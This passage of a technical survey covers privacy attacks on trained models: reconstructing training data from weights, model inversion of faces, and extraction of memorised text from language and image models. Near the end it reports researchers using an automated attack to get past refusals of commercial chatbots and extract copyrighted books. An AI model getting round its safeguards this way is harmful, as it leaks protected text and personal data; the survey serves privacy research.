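| $(0, 0.2)$ | $(0.1, 0.2)$ | $(0.1, 0.084)$ |

The two examples have no vertical component, so training on them never changes the second weight. Of the four examples, two now have $q = 1$ and two have $q = -1$. The misclassified pair has the stronger pull, 0.73 against 0.27, so the second weight falls and keeps shrinking towards zero as training continues. An attacker who knows that it started at 0.2 can tell at the end which set the developer used. If the second weight ends near zero, an attacker who doesn't know the start can't tell, because that result fits the four examples from any start and the two examples from a start at zero.

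Even when the initial weights are known, different training sets can produce the same final weights. The example $(-2, 0)$ with label $-1$ changes the weights exactly as $(2, 0)$ with label 1 does, so training on either one alone gives the same path as training on both, whatever the initial weights. This illustrates the ambiguity but does not prove that it occurs in deep networks. Loo and colleagues proved that the weight change determines the training set, but only at infinite width. The one-weight example of simulated training had two false solutions even though the attacker knew the initial weight.

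Research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular records from a trained model, has studied how often different data can produce the same training steps. A dishonest developer could leave the model unchanged and invent a training history that omits the record to be deleted. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that if every training step on either of two data sets can be reproduced exactly with the other, any model that can result from training on one can also result from training on the other.

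Such imitations can involve very different data. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, constructed a loss that depends on an example only through its distance from the origin, so $(5, 0)$ and $(0, 5)$ produce identical gradients. But they proved that imitations are rare. For smooth models, the volume of inputs whose gradient comes within $\varepsilon$ of a given gradient shrinks at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the number of values per input and $r$ depends on the model. For linear regression $r$ is 2, so with inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, halving $\varepsilon$ divides this bound by about $10^{462}$. Searches that match gradients do not get close enough to find an exact imitation, so *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) turns the problem into a system of linear equations.

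This helps an attacker slightly, because a recovered example that closely reproduces a gradient is unlikely to do so by chance. But a reconstruction attack searches for inputs that match, so it can still find rare false matches. The final weights also reflect only the sum of many steps, which is easier to match than each step individually.

### Whether longer training protects the data

Refael and colleagues draw a surprising conclusion from their theorems, that networks trained for longer are less exposed to this attack. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the mismatch that remains in the stationarity equation at the end of training. Along a direction $\nu$ of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the data, an example $x$ can split at least as far as

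$$\min_j \frac{|w_j \cdot x + b_j|}{\varepsilon}$$

where the numerator is the input to hidden unit $j$. If the smallest such input is 0.01, a mismatch of 0.1 guarantees room for a split of only 0.1, while a mismatch of 0.001 guarantees a split of 10. Longer training reduces the mismatch and so increases the guaranteed room.

Haim and colleagues found that training for more epochs improved their reconstructions, although the gain between 10,000 and a million epochs was small. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem is about which false sets exist and the experiment tested where a search ends up. The theorem also gives only a minimum guarantee, so a small guarantee for a briefly trained network does not mean that it has fewer false solutions.

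Refael and colleagues ran no experiment that varied the number of epochs. Oz and colleagues did, and the number of good reconstructions rose quickly early in training. Their experiments are the better guide for a developer deciding how long to train, and they give no reason to expect that training longer protects the data.

### Searches that start in the wrong place

False solutions matter in practice if searches find them. To test whether they do, Refael and colleagues drew 500 random points from a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions and trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on them for 500,000 epochs. They then ran the attack of Haim and colleagues without its prior, starting the dummy points on spheres of different radii. The farther the starting radius was from 1, the farther the five best reconstructions were from the real points.

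The final loss was between 330 and 332 in every run, so an attacker could not have used it to pick the good runs. But the false solutions in the theorems have a loss near zero, so these searches did not find them. The loss may come mostly from what remains of the network's starting weights, a problem Loo and colleagues found with the original attack. With PyTorch's default random initialization, a first layer of this size starts with a squared length of about 333. The experiment therefore shows that the attack is sensitive to its starting point, which is weaker evidence than convergence to false training sets would be.

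Their other experiment used CIFAR-10 images with a constant added to every pixel. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions showed vague features of a few training images and looked like averages of several. With a shift of 5, the attack failed completely. Pixel values normally lie between −1 and 1, so an attacker who expected ordinary images would have started the search far from the shifted ones.

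Refael and colleagues suggest this as a defence, in which the developer shifts the training data by a secret amount, but their evidence is weak. They adjusted the first-layer biases of Haim and colleagues' trained network so that it gave the same answers on shifted inputs, instead of retraining it on shifted images. They argue that this is equivalent to retraining, but the gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input value, so training on shifted images would have moved the weights differently. With their original $\lambda_i$, the shifted images no longer satisfy the stationarity equation for the edited network. The attack may have failed because of the edit rather than the shift.

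The defence would also be hard to keep secret. The product has to shift every new image before classifying it, so an attacker who copies the weights from a device would probably find the shift there too. If the shift is the same for every pixel, the attacker can try a range of values. Refael and colleagues accept that an attacker might infer the range of the data from the model.

The searches that Runkel and colleagues started from noise and from photographs give more direct evidence of false solutions. The table shows the squared distance between the classifier's real weights and the weights produced by training on the recovered images.

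| Where the search started | Linear classifier | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0011 | 0.00006 |
| The real training images | 0.0014 | 0.0017 |
| Photographs not used in training | 0.0030 | 0.0064 |

Noise fitted the weights better than the real training images did, nearly 30 times better for the network with a hidden layer. The search that began at the real images stayed close to them, so they were also a solution, but the loss gave no reason to prefer them.

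The attack of Buzaglo and colleagues behaved similarly when Runkel and colleagues started it from photographs not used for training. Most of the results were the starting photographs, and only one was a training image. Starting from noise whose strength had not been tuned gave at most three natural-looking pictures.

Runkel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty preserves some privacy, because an attacker can't be sure that a plausible picture is real. This protection is limited, since an attacker with five plausible faces, four of them real, could investigate all five.

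### Networks that provably reveal their data

*Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran, 2024) also proves a result in the attacker's favour, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single number as input. The output of such a network is a line with a kink for each hidden unit. An attacker can use the kinks and the places where the output reaches the margin to build a finite list of candidates, at least a quarter of which are training points, regardless of the number of training examples or hidden units.

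Two of any three neighbouring kinks belong to units that switch on in the same direction. If there were no training point between those two kinks, both units would be active on the same training examples, and the KKT conditions would force them to be the same unit. So there must be a training point on the margin somewhere between the outer kinks. The network has only two straight pieces there, and each can reach the margin at most once on the positive side and once on the negative side, which leaves at most four candidates for that point. A separate argument covers networks that run flat along the margin.

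The split lemma doesn't rule out this attack because the attacker also uses the margin. On a sloping piece, only the original example is exactly at the margin, so neither half of a split would be. The perpendicular splits of Refael and colleagues pass this check only because the output doesn't change in those directions. But the result needs strong assumptions. The attacker must know the margin, the weights must be a local optimum of the maximum-margin problem, and at least one unit must be active on every training example. Each record is also a single number, which is much simpler than an image.

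For inputs with many dimensions, Smorodinsky and colleagues instead proved that a membership test works. If the training examples are nearly perpendicular to each other, almost surely all of them lie on the margin, while a fresh example from the same source gets an output much closer to zero. The attacker only needs to run a candidate through the network and check the size of the output. The theory suggests that the test needs about 400 dimensions for 20 training points, but when they tried it with 5,000 fresh points, nearly all of those fell below the margin at 100 dimensions, and about 80% did at 20.

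Shen and colleagues proved the strongest positive result for reconstruction, a theorem about hidden units that raise their input to the third power or higher. They extended it to any polynomial activation of degree three or higher. Higher powers help because a curved function responds differently to an average of examples than to the examples themselves. Merging or splitting examples therefore changes the sum of gradients, whereas with ReLU it can leave the sum unchanged.

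This also explains an apparent conflict between two papers. Shen and colleagues split samples to free a stalled search, but the split lemma describes the same operation, which would leave the loss unchanged in a pure ReLU network. Splitting can help only where the gradient curves as the image changes, and the smoothed ReLU slope that Haim and colleagues use in their search presumably supplies some curvature.

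Shen and colleagues added sample splitting to the attack of Loo and colleagues on networks trained on 100 images and saw modest gains. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 images they selected from the better reconstructions, 21 improved, but images that the attack had recovered badly hardly changed. When they ran the attack of Haim and colleagues on 500 images without splitting, the loss fell steadily, while the reconstructions improved at first and then got worse.

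### What a prior adds, and how to check a result

If several training sets fit the weights, a prior determines which one the search finds. Even a weak prior can matter a great deal, as in the sphere experiment, where the right scale for the initial noise made the difference between success and failure. Haim and colleagues recovered 20 points on a circle with no penalty on the values, but those points span the plane, so there was no perpendicular direction to drift along, whereas images have thousands of such directions.

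A preference for smooth images is useful for a related reason. Natural photographs vary least in fine, grainy patterns, so false examples can probably differ most from the real ones in those patterns. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels discourages such patterns, which may be part of why it helped SimuDy so much.

A strong prior can make a failed reconstruction look successful, so the attacker also needs a way to check the result without the training set.

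A low loss is not enough to identify a training example, because noise also fitted the weights well in tests by Runkel and colleagues. The margin test is more informative. Only examples on the margin can be recovered from the KKT conditions, so an attacker can discard any candidate whose output falls well short of it. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because although the test separates training examples from fresh ones, the false examples of Refael and colleagues also lie on the margin.

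Another check is whether many separate searches reach similar results, which Oz and colleagues used to pick out good candidates. This works only if the starting points are really different, since searches that all begin from similar photographs could lead to the same mistake.

An attacker could also hold back some of the weights, reconstruct the images from the rest, and check whether training on those images reproduces the weights held back. This would detect images that fit by accident, and it is practical when the weights far outnumber the pixel values. It would not detect an exact split or merge, which fits every weight as well as the real images do. For a fine-tuned model, an intermediate checkpoint would be a stricter test, because false data would have to reproduce the checkpoint as well as the final weights.

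The attacker can also estimate a false-positive rate, much as Maciazek and Allison did, by training similar networks on other images and running the same attack on those networks. If the attack produces a picture of the same person or scene from networks that were not trained on it, the picture came from the prior.

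## Model inversion: recovering what a class looks like

Model inversion searches for the input that a trained model scores highest for a chosen class. A reconstruction attack instead searches for images that explain how training produced the weights. The model inversion objective does not refer to the training set, so the input that maximizes it need not be a training image.

Let $p_\theta(c \mid x)$ be the probability that a classifier with weights $\theta$ gives to class $c$ for an input $x$. The attacker solves

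$$\min_{x}\; -\log p_\theta(c \mid x) + \lambda R(x)$$

where $R$ is an optional penalty on unnatural images. The search usually starts from noise and changes the pixels in whatever direction raises the model's confidence.

Suppose a classifier has weights $(1, 0)$ and learned from one example per class, $(1, 1)$ with label 1 and $(-1, 1)$ with label $-1$. Its output is the first value of the input. If values must lie between $-1$ and 1, an inversion for label 1 that starts at $(0.2, -0.3)$ ends at $(1, -0.3)$. The second value doesn't change because it doesn't affect the output.

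The attack of Haim and colleagues recovered all 20 training points around a circle, but inversion found only seven of them. Those seven lay at local peaks or troughs of the network's output. At the other points, the output was on the correct side of zero but more extreme nearby, so the search moved past them. For the networks trained on 500 images, Haim and colleagues used inversion to produce 40,000 images from many starting points and settings. Most were similar blurry pictures, probably averages of each class, and an average of many kinds of animal doesn't resemble any one of them.

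### From drug doses to faces

The first attack called model inversion, in 2014, targeted a model used to choose a starting dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The attacker knows a patient's dose, demographic details and medical history, and wants to learn a genetic marker. The attack tries each possible value of the marker and keeps the one that best explains the dose, taking into account how common each value is. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* that the attack works almost equally well on patients outside the training set, because it exploits a general link between genes and doses that the model was supposed to learn.

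Model inversion can be more precise for people who were in the training set. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes an attack on decision trees built from lifestyle surveys, which included questions about infidelity. The published trees listed how many training respondents had followed each branch. Using those counts, the attack inferred sensitive answers with no false positives for people known to be in the training set, but it was much less precise for others.

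A face image with 10,304 pixel values has too many possible versions to try them all, so Fredrikson and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust an image until it raised the model's confidence score for a person's name. They then asked online workers to use the recovered image to pick the person out of a line-up. For the simplest of three face-recognition models, the workers were right more than 80% of the time, and the most skilled almost 95% of the time. Results for the other two models were worse but still far above chance. Rounding the reported confidence scores weakened the attack considerably, though the researchers did not test an attack adapted to rounding.

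On deep networks, the same search tends to produce noise that the network classifies with great confidence. Later attacks therefore add information about what real images look like. DeepInversion, which Yin and colleagues proposed in 2020, takes it from the network itself. It penalises any gap, in each layer $l$, between the dummy images' mean and variance, $\hat\mu_l$ and $\hat\sigma_l^2$, and the averages $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ that batch normalisation stores during training:

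$$R_{\text{BN}} = \sum_l \big\|\hat\mu_l - \mu_l\big\| + \sum_l \big\|\hat\sigma_l^2 - \sigma_l^2\big\|$$

The stored statistics are averages over training images of every class, so they help the search find natural-looking images but do not single out any particular training image.

The other remedy is an image generator. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *The Secret Revealer*, trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on public images. In a GAN, one network learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. The attacker searches only the generator's input $z$, a short list of numbers, and returns the image $G(z)$:

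$$\min_{z}\; -\log p_\theta(c \mid G(z)) + \lambda L_{\text{prior}}(z)$$

where $L_{\text{prior}}$ penalises unrealistic images. Bayes' rule shows what the generator adds. The images most typical of a class are those with a high $p(x \mid c)$, which is proportional to $p(c \mid x)\,p(x)$. The classifier supplies only the first factor, and the generator keeps the search among images for which the second is not tiny.

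Zhang and colleagues reported that this improved face identification by about 75% over earlier attacks. Plug & Play Attacks (PPA, 2022) uses a ready-made generator that works against many classifiers, and it has become the standard test for high-resolution images. *DiffMI* (2025) instead uses a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step.

Better generators have not made inversion reproduce training images closely. In *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) tested three generator-based attacks on handwritten digits under very favourable conditions. They trained the generators on the classifier's own training data and kept the best of 50 candidates for each target image. The average SSIM was still only 0.49 to 0.56, although the classifiers assigned 73% to 95% of the results to the right digit.

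The main attack in their study gets exact copies by using a tampered open-source training tool, which hides training images in the weights while the developer trains the model. The attacker later recovers the images with an SSIM of about 1. Of 30 software students who used such a tool, only one spotted the malicious code. The attack is a serious risk for developers who run training code they haven't checked, but it is not inversion, and it doesn't show how much training data a model stores in ordinary training.

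### When a class is one person

A face-recognition model usually has one class for each person. Inverting a class then gives a picture of what that person looks like, which is a privacy harm even if the picture matches no training photograph. Shokri and colleagues describe the result as an average of the person's photographs. Haim and colleagues add that it might resemble any picture of the person, whether or not the model was trained on that picture.

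Inversion need not recover a training image even when a class contains a single photograph, which is then also the class average. The classifier with weights $(1, 0)$ had one example per class, yet inversion did not recover the second value. Inversion returns a training image only if the model's confidence peaks at that image. Maciazek and Allison did recover faces from classes with one photograph, but their reconstructor used the classifier's weights directly and did not search for a high confidence score.

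The classifier's leak is harder to measure if the attacker's generator was trained on photographs of the target. MIT Technology Review's *AI fake-face generators can be rewound to reveal the real faces* (2021) describes a team led by a researcher named Webster, which generated faces with a GAN and used face recognition to compare them with the GAN's training photographs. In many cases the team found several photographs of a real person who seemed to match the generated face. If an inversion attack used such a generator, most of the likeness might come from the generator. The classifier would still leak something, because it would pick that face out of all the faces the generator can make and connect it to a name. To measure this leak separately, researchers have to keep the target people out of the generator's training data.

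### Whether the picture shows the right person

Researchers usually score these attacks with a second classifier, as in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (Chen, Kahla and colleagues, 2020). They train it on the same private photographs as the target model and count an attack as successful if this classifier assigns the reconstructed image to the right person. They use a different network to guard against images that fool only the target model.

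Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that this safeguard often fails. They compared the second classifier's classifications with those of Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose Google model that can read images. They showed Gemini each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target and asked whether it was the same person. The table gives the success rates for some of their 27 set-ups.

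| Attack and target network | Generator's training images | Second classifier | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA on ResNet-18 | Photographs of other people | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI on ResNet-18 | Photographs of other people | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI on ResNet-18 | Faces in works of art | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLGMI on VGG-16 | Other celebrities from the same collection | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLGMI on VGG-16 | Photographs from another collection | 88.7% | 48.5% |

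No attack reached 80% when judged by Gemini. The last two rows use the same target network and attack, so the difference between them shows how much the result depends on the generator.

Ho and colleagues explain the gap with adversarial examples, inputs that mislead a classifier but not a person. The best-known kind adds a tiny change to a photograph that makes the classifier give the wrong label. In the less familiar kind, called Type I, the image changes so much that a person would no longer give it the same label, but the classifier still does. An inverted image that the target model accepts but that doesn't look like the person it is meant to show fits this definition. Adversarial examples often fool other networks too, especially those that learned the same task from similar data, as the second classifier did.

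To test this, they gave a second classifier the reconstructions that did not show the right person. It accepted 89% of them, but only 0.9% of photographs of strangers that they had randomly labelled with a target's name. The second classifier is clearly too lenient, but part of the leniency may come from partial likeness, because a failed reconstruction may have some of the target's features, while a random stranger usually has few.

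The measured error also depends on which judge is used as the reference. With Gemini's verdicts as the reference, the second classifier wrongly accepted 41% to 99% of failed reconstructions, depending on the set-up. In a smaller comparison with human judgement, the classifier's false-positive rate was 43.7% and Gemini's was 15.1%.

The problem also affects comparisons between defences. One defence fine-tunes only a network's later layers on the private photographs. It cut PPA's success rate on a ResNet-101 from 85% to 34% when measured with the second classifier, but only from 29% to 25% when measured with Gemini.

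*DiffMI* defends scoring with other face-recognition models, arguing that a match shows the image could impersonate the person on other systems. Such impersonation is a real danger for face-based logins. But an image can match without showing the person's face, so a match is weaker evidence that the attack has revealed what the person looks like.

Standard tests can also underestimate an attack. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) suspected that some defences merely caused PPA's search to stall. With the ordinary classification loss, the gradient on the target class's score shrinks as the model grows more confident, to 0.01 in size at 99% confidence. PPA uses a different loss to avoid this, but its search can still get stuck on a defended model. Smith and colleagues tried a loss that in effect aims for 105% confidence,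 which keeps the gradient at about 0.06 when the model is 99% confident, and made the initial steps ten times longer. Against a defence called NegLS, the success rate rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. Across the 13 kinds of model they tested, most of them defended, almost every success rate on one face collection rose, by a factor of up to 6.59.

Their scores come from a second classifier, so some of the increase could come from more images fooling it. But the NegLS reconstructions also became much closer to real photographs of the targets, as measured by a separate face-recognition network, so at least part of that gain is probably real.

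Smith and colleagues also rescored the same images with a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. The success rate rose from 43% to 90% for one target model and fell from 82% to 46% for the undefended model. They don't treat either classifier as correct, and the disagreement is a good reason not to trust a success rate from only one.

### Inversion without memorisation

If inversion recovers what a class looks like, it should not need a model that has memorised its training images. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, tested this in two ways. First, they shuffled the names in a collection of face photographs and trained a ResNet-152 on it. The network learned 99.6% of the shuffled labels, which it could do only by memorising them, and inversion failed. Each class now contained photographs of many different people,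 so there was no common face to find. An attack that works from the weights might still recover the photographs.

In the second test, they deleted about 97% of the pixels in every photograph before training. PPA still produced images that the second classifier assigned to the right person 59% of the time for a ResNet-152 and 55% for a ResNet-18. For networks of similar accuracy trained on complete photographs, the rates were 63% and 62%. The attack can't have recovered the deleted pixels from the weights, because the networks were not trained on them. The generator must have filled them in, using what it had learned about faces and what the classifier had learned from the remaining pixels.

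Torp and colleagues think that a model's vulnerability to inversion depends on which features it uses. Some features, such as the shape of a face, are visible to people and survive small changes to the image. Others help the classifier but are too faint for people to see, and tiny changes can destroy them. Inverting a model that relies on faint features produces an image that the model classifies as the person but that doesn't look like them. To test the idea, Torp and colleagues trained networks to favour faint features, which cut PPA's success rate from 84% to 6.5%. In later tests by Smith and colleagues, this was the only defence that their stronger attacks barely affected. But tiny changes to an image more easily cause these networks to misclassify it, which is a serious drawback in face recognition.

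## Extraction: getting generative models to output their training data

Model inversion has to search for an image because a classifier outputs only scores. A generative model outputs text or images directly, and some of these can be copies of its training data.

### Why sampling can return training data

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the text so far. To generate text, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Training lowers a loss that depends on the probabilities of the tokens that really came next:

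$$\ell(x) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The loss on a passage reaches zero only if the model gives every token in it a probability of 1, and the model would then recite the passage without a mistake. Training rarely gets near that point, because the model has too few weights to store billions of passages word for word and gets a lower loss by learning which tokens usually follow others. But training does get close for some passages, and if the model starts generating one of them, it will probably continue to the end.

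The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For 50 tokens, or about 38 words, it falls quickly as the model becomes less certain of each token:

| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 194 |
| 0.5 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | about 10¹⁵ |

A model that gives each correct token of a 50-token passage a 90% chance has learned the passage well, yet sampling from it would produce the whole passage only about once in 200 attempts.

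Image generators can leak training data in a similar way. If a diffusion model has memorised a training image, denoising can produce that image from many different starting noise patterns.

### Measures of extraction

The usual test is discoverable extraction, as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. The researcher gives the model 50 tokens from a text in its training set and lets it continue with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Extraction succeeds if the next 50 tokens match the original exactly. The test suits base models, which continue whatever text they receive, better than chatbots, which tend to reply to it.

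A real attacker usually doesn't have the training text to use as a prompt. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) therefore studies extractable memorisation, the training data that an attacker can efficiently recover by querying a model without knowing its training set. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) treats discoverable extraction as a loose upper bound on what an attacker could recover, and extraction without the training set as a loose lower bound on what the model has memorised. Discoverable extraction is not a true upper bound, because greedy decoding follows a single path and misses passages that the model would often produce under ordinary sampling.

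Probabilistic extraction avoids that problem by calculating the product above directly. Given the text and the weights, one pass through the model gives the probability of every token, without generating any text. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 0.87 per token. A Llama 1 model with 30 billion weights assigned one quotation from *The Great Gatsby* a probability of 35%, so it would complete the quotation word for word about once in three attempts.

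### Early attacks on text and image models

A language model's average loss can hide individual training passages with a far lower loss. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) looked for such passages in GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. GPT-2's loss on its training text was only about 10% lower than on new text, and before 2020 many researchers expected large language models not to leak training data because they didn't overfit.

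Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples, some from an empty prompt and some after a few words of web text. Ranking the samples by the model's own probability was a poor way to find copies of training data, because the top of the list filled up with text such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or one phrase repeated over and over. They therefore compared the model's probability with a second measure of predictability, such as how far ordinary compression software could shrink the text. A high probability means little for a repeated phrase, which shrinks to almost nothing, but for a random-looking identifier, which hardly shrinks, it suggests that the text was in the training data.

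"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" checked the 1,800 samples that seemed most likely to be memorised, using web searches and OpenAI's help, and found 604 distinct memorised passages. The best combination of prompt and ranking measure yielded 67 copies of training text per 100 samples, compared with nine for an empty prompt and ranking by the model's own probability. Of the 604 passages, 46 contained people's names, not counting news stories, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals.

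Nasr and colleagues later used existing methods to extract gigabytes of training data from open models such as Pythia and GPT-Neo. Extracting data from ChatGPT was harder because it had been trained as a chatbot to answer instead of continuing text. One kind of prompt made it stop behaving like a chatbot and emit training data at 150 times the usual rate.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports over a hundred near-identical copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and Imagen, Google's image generator. The copies included company logos and photographs of identifiable people. The attack generated many images and used membership inference to flag the likely copies. In tests on CIFAR-10, diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as GANs.

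### Whole books in open models

These early studies measured how much a model leaks overall, which is a poor guide to how much it leaks of any particular text. Cooper and colleagues measured leakage separately for each of 200 books in 14 models whose weights are public. All the books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several of the models' developers had used for training.

For each book, they took a window of 100 tokens, calculated the probability of its second half given its first half, then moved the window forward ten characters and repeated the calculation. *The Great Gatsby* produced about 27,000 windows. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one passage whose probability reaches a chosen threshold. The table gives coverage for the first Harry Potter book and for *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel.

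| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion weights | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All three models had trained on both books, so training on a book isn't enough for a model to memorise it. Most models had memorised little of most books. The larger Llama 3.1 model had an average extraction rate of only about 0.6% on random passages from Books3, although it had memorised a few books almost completely.

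The coverage test supplies half of each window as the prompt, so high coverage doesn't necessarily mean that someone could extract a book. Cooper and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 the first few words of Harry Potter and let it continue from its own output. The result matched the 304-page book with a similarity of 0.992 out of 1. Apart from the opening words, the only text their program supplied from the book was the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter.

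Low coverage is weaker evidence, since a longer prompt can extract more. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in the larger Llama 3.1 model rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The extra context didn't make text published after the model's training extractable. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books from 2025, only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold.

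### Counting copies with small differences

A copy with one comma out of place fails an exact-match test, although it reveals just as much. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, therefore counted continuations within five edits of the original, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one token. They tested OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights, on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data:

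| How the passage counts as extracted | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| The single greedy continuation matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| The total probability of matching text is at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The bottom-right figure is more than four times the top-left one, which is the usual measure. It is also the hardest to calculate, because replacing even two of 50 tokens allows more than a trillion variants. Estimating their total probability by sampling could take about 100,000 attempts per passage.

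Cooper and colleagues used beam search instead. It keeps the 20 most likely partial continuations, extends each with its 40 most likely next tokens, and keeps the best 20 of those 800. After the last token it keeps all 800, and they add up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original. This total can underestimate the probability of generating a near-copy but can't overestimate it, because the search may have dropped some near-copies. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

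Counting near-copies can make a large difference for a single passage. A Llama 1 model with 13 billion weights had a 14% chance of producing one *Gatsby* quotation exactly, but at least a 72% chance of producing it with up to five edits. For the largest Llama 2 model, 1,606 overlapping passages from that book passed the 0.1% threshold only when near-copies counted. For 1,289 of them, the exact text had no chance of appearing under the sampling method used, often because of something as small as a space after a dash.

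### Telling a copy from a good guess

A match, especially a short one, can also happen by chance. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. An earlier method counted a text as extracted if a search could find a prompt, shorter than the text, that made the model produce it. The search found such a prompt for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model was trained.

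To measure how often a model completes a passage it has not memorised, Cooper and colleagues ran greedy extraction with OLMo 2 on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data and 5,000 from articles written later. When a match required only ten tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages. From the newer articles, they estimated that 1.84% of passages the model had not memorised would also match, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were no better than good guesses. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only newer passage that matched turned out to contain older text.

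They turned this comparison into a general test. The researcher calculates the probability of the suspect passage and of $N$ similar passages that the model can't have seen. If $k$ of those score at least as high as the suspect, the test gives it a value of

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + k}{N + 1}$$

A passage that ranks above all 999 comparison passages gets a p-value of 0.001. Treating only values that low as evidence of memorisation limits false alarms to one in a thousand passages, provided the comparison passages are similar to the one being tested. Maciazek and Allison did something close to this for images when they measured how often their reconstructor succeeded by chance.

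The test can also identify memorised passages that no attacker could extract. For each of four books, Cooper and colleagues used a newer book by the same author as the comparison. The highest probability that Llama 3.1 gave to any 50-token passage from the newer book was between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, depending on the author. Even a probability of one in a billion for a passage from the older book was therefore far too high to be explained by guessing.

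By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. An attacker making a thousand attempts a second would need, on average, more than twice the age of the universe to produce a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$. Cooper and colleagues propose reserving the term extractable memorisation for passages that pass the comparison and that a realistic number of attempts would almost certainly produce. An attacker who has a candidate text and can calculate its probability can still use the less likely passages for membership inference.

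### Commercial chatbots

Companies train their chatbots to refuse to recite copyrighted text, and some also filter the output. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial chatbots on 13 books in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and, if it continued correctly, repeatedly asked it for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team used an automated attack to get past their safeguards.

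The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter book. The share counts only near-exact passages in the right order, each with at least 100 matching words.

| Model | Share of the book | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
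| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

By comparison, the longest exact passage that Nasr and colleagues had extracted from ChatGPT was slightly over 4,000 characters.

Harry Potter was unusually easy to extract. Most runs recovered 10% of a book or less, even though Ahmed and colleagues had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 was known to have memorised. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, returned more than 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright. The team warns against ranking the models by these figures because the settings differed between models. All four models date from 2025, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

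The low figure for GPT-4.1 understates how much text it had memorised, because its refusals limited the attack without removing that text from its weights. It refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, but restarting from the openings of later chapters extracted more text.

### What repetition does

Text that occurs many times in the training data is the easiest to extract. Each copy contributes a gradient that makes the model more likely to output that text, so a passage with a hundred copies contributes a hundred such gradients in every epoch.

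Cooper and colleagues extracted four short passages of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates from Phi 4, a Microsoft model, even though it did not train on whole copyrighted books. The passages were widely quoted texts, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. The seven largest models in the study had all memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*, which contain famous lines.

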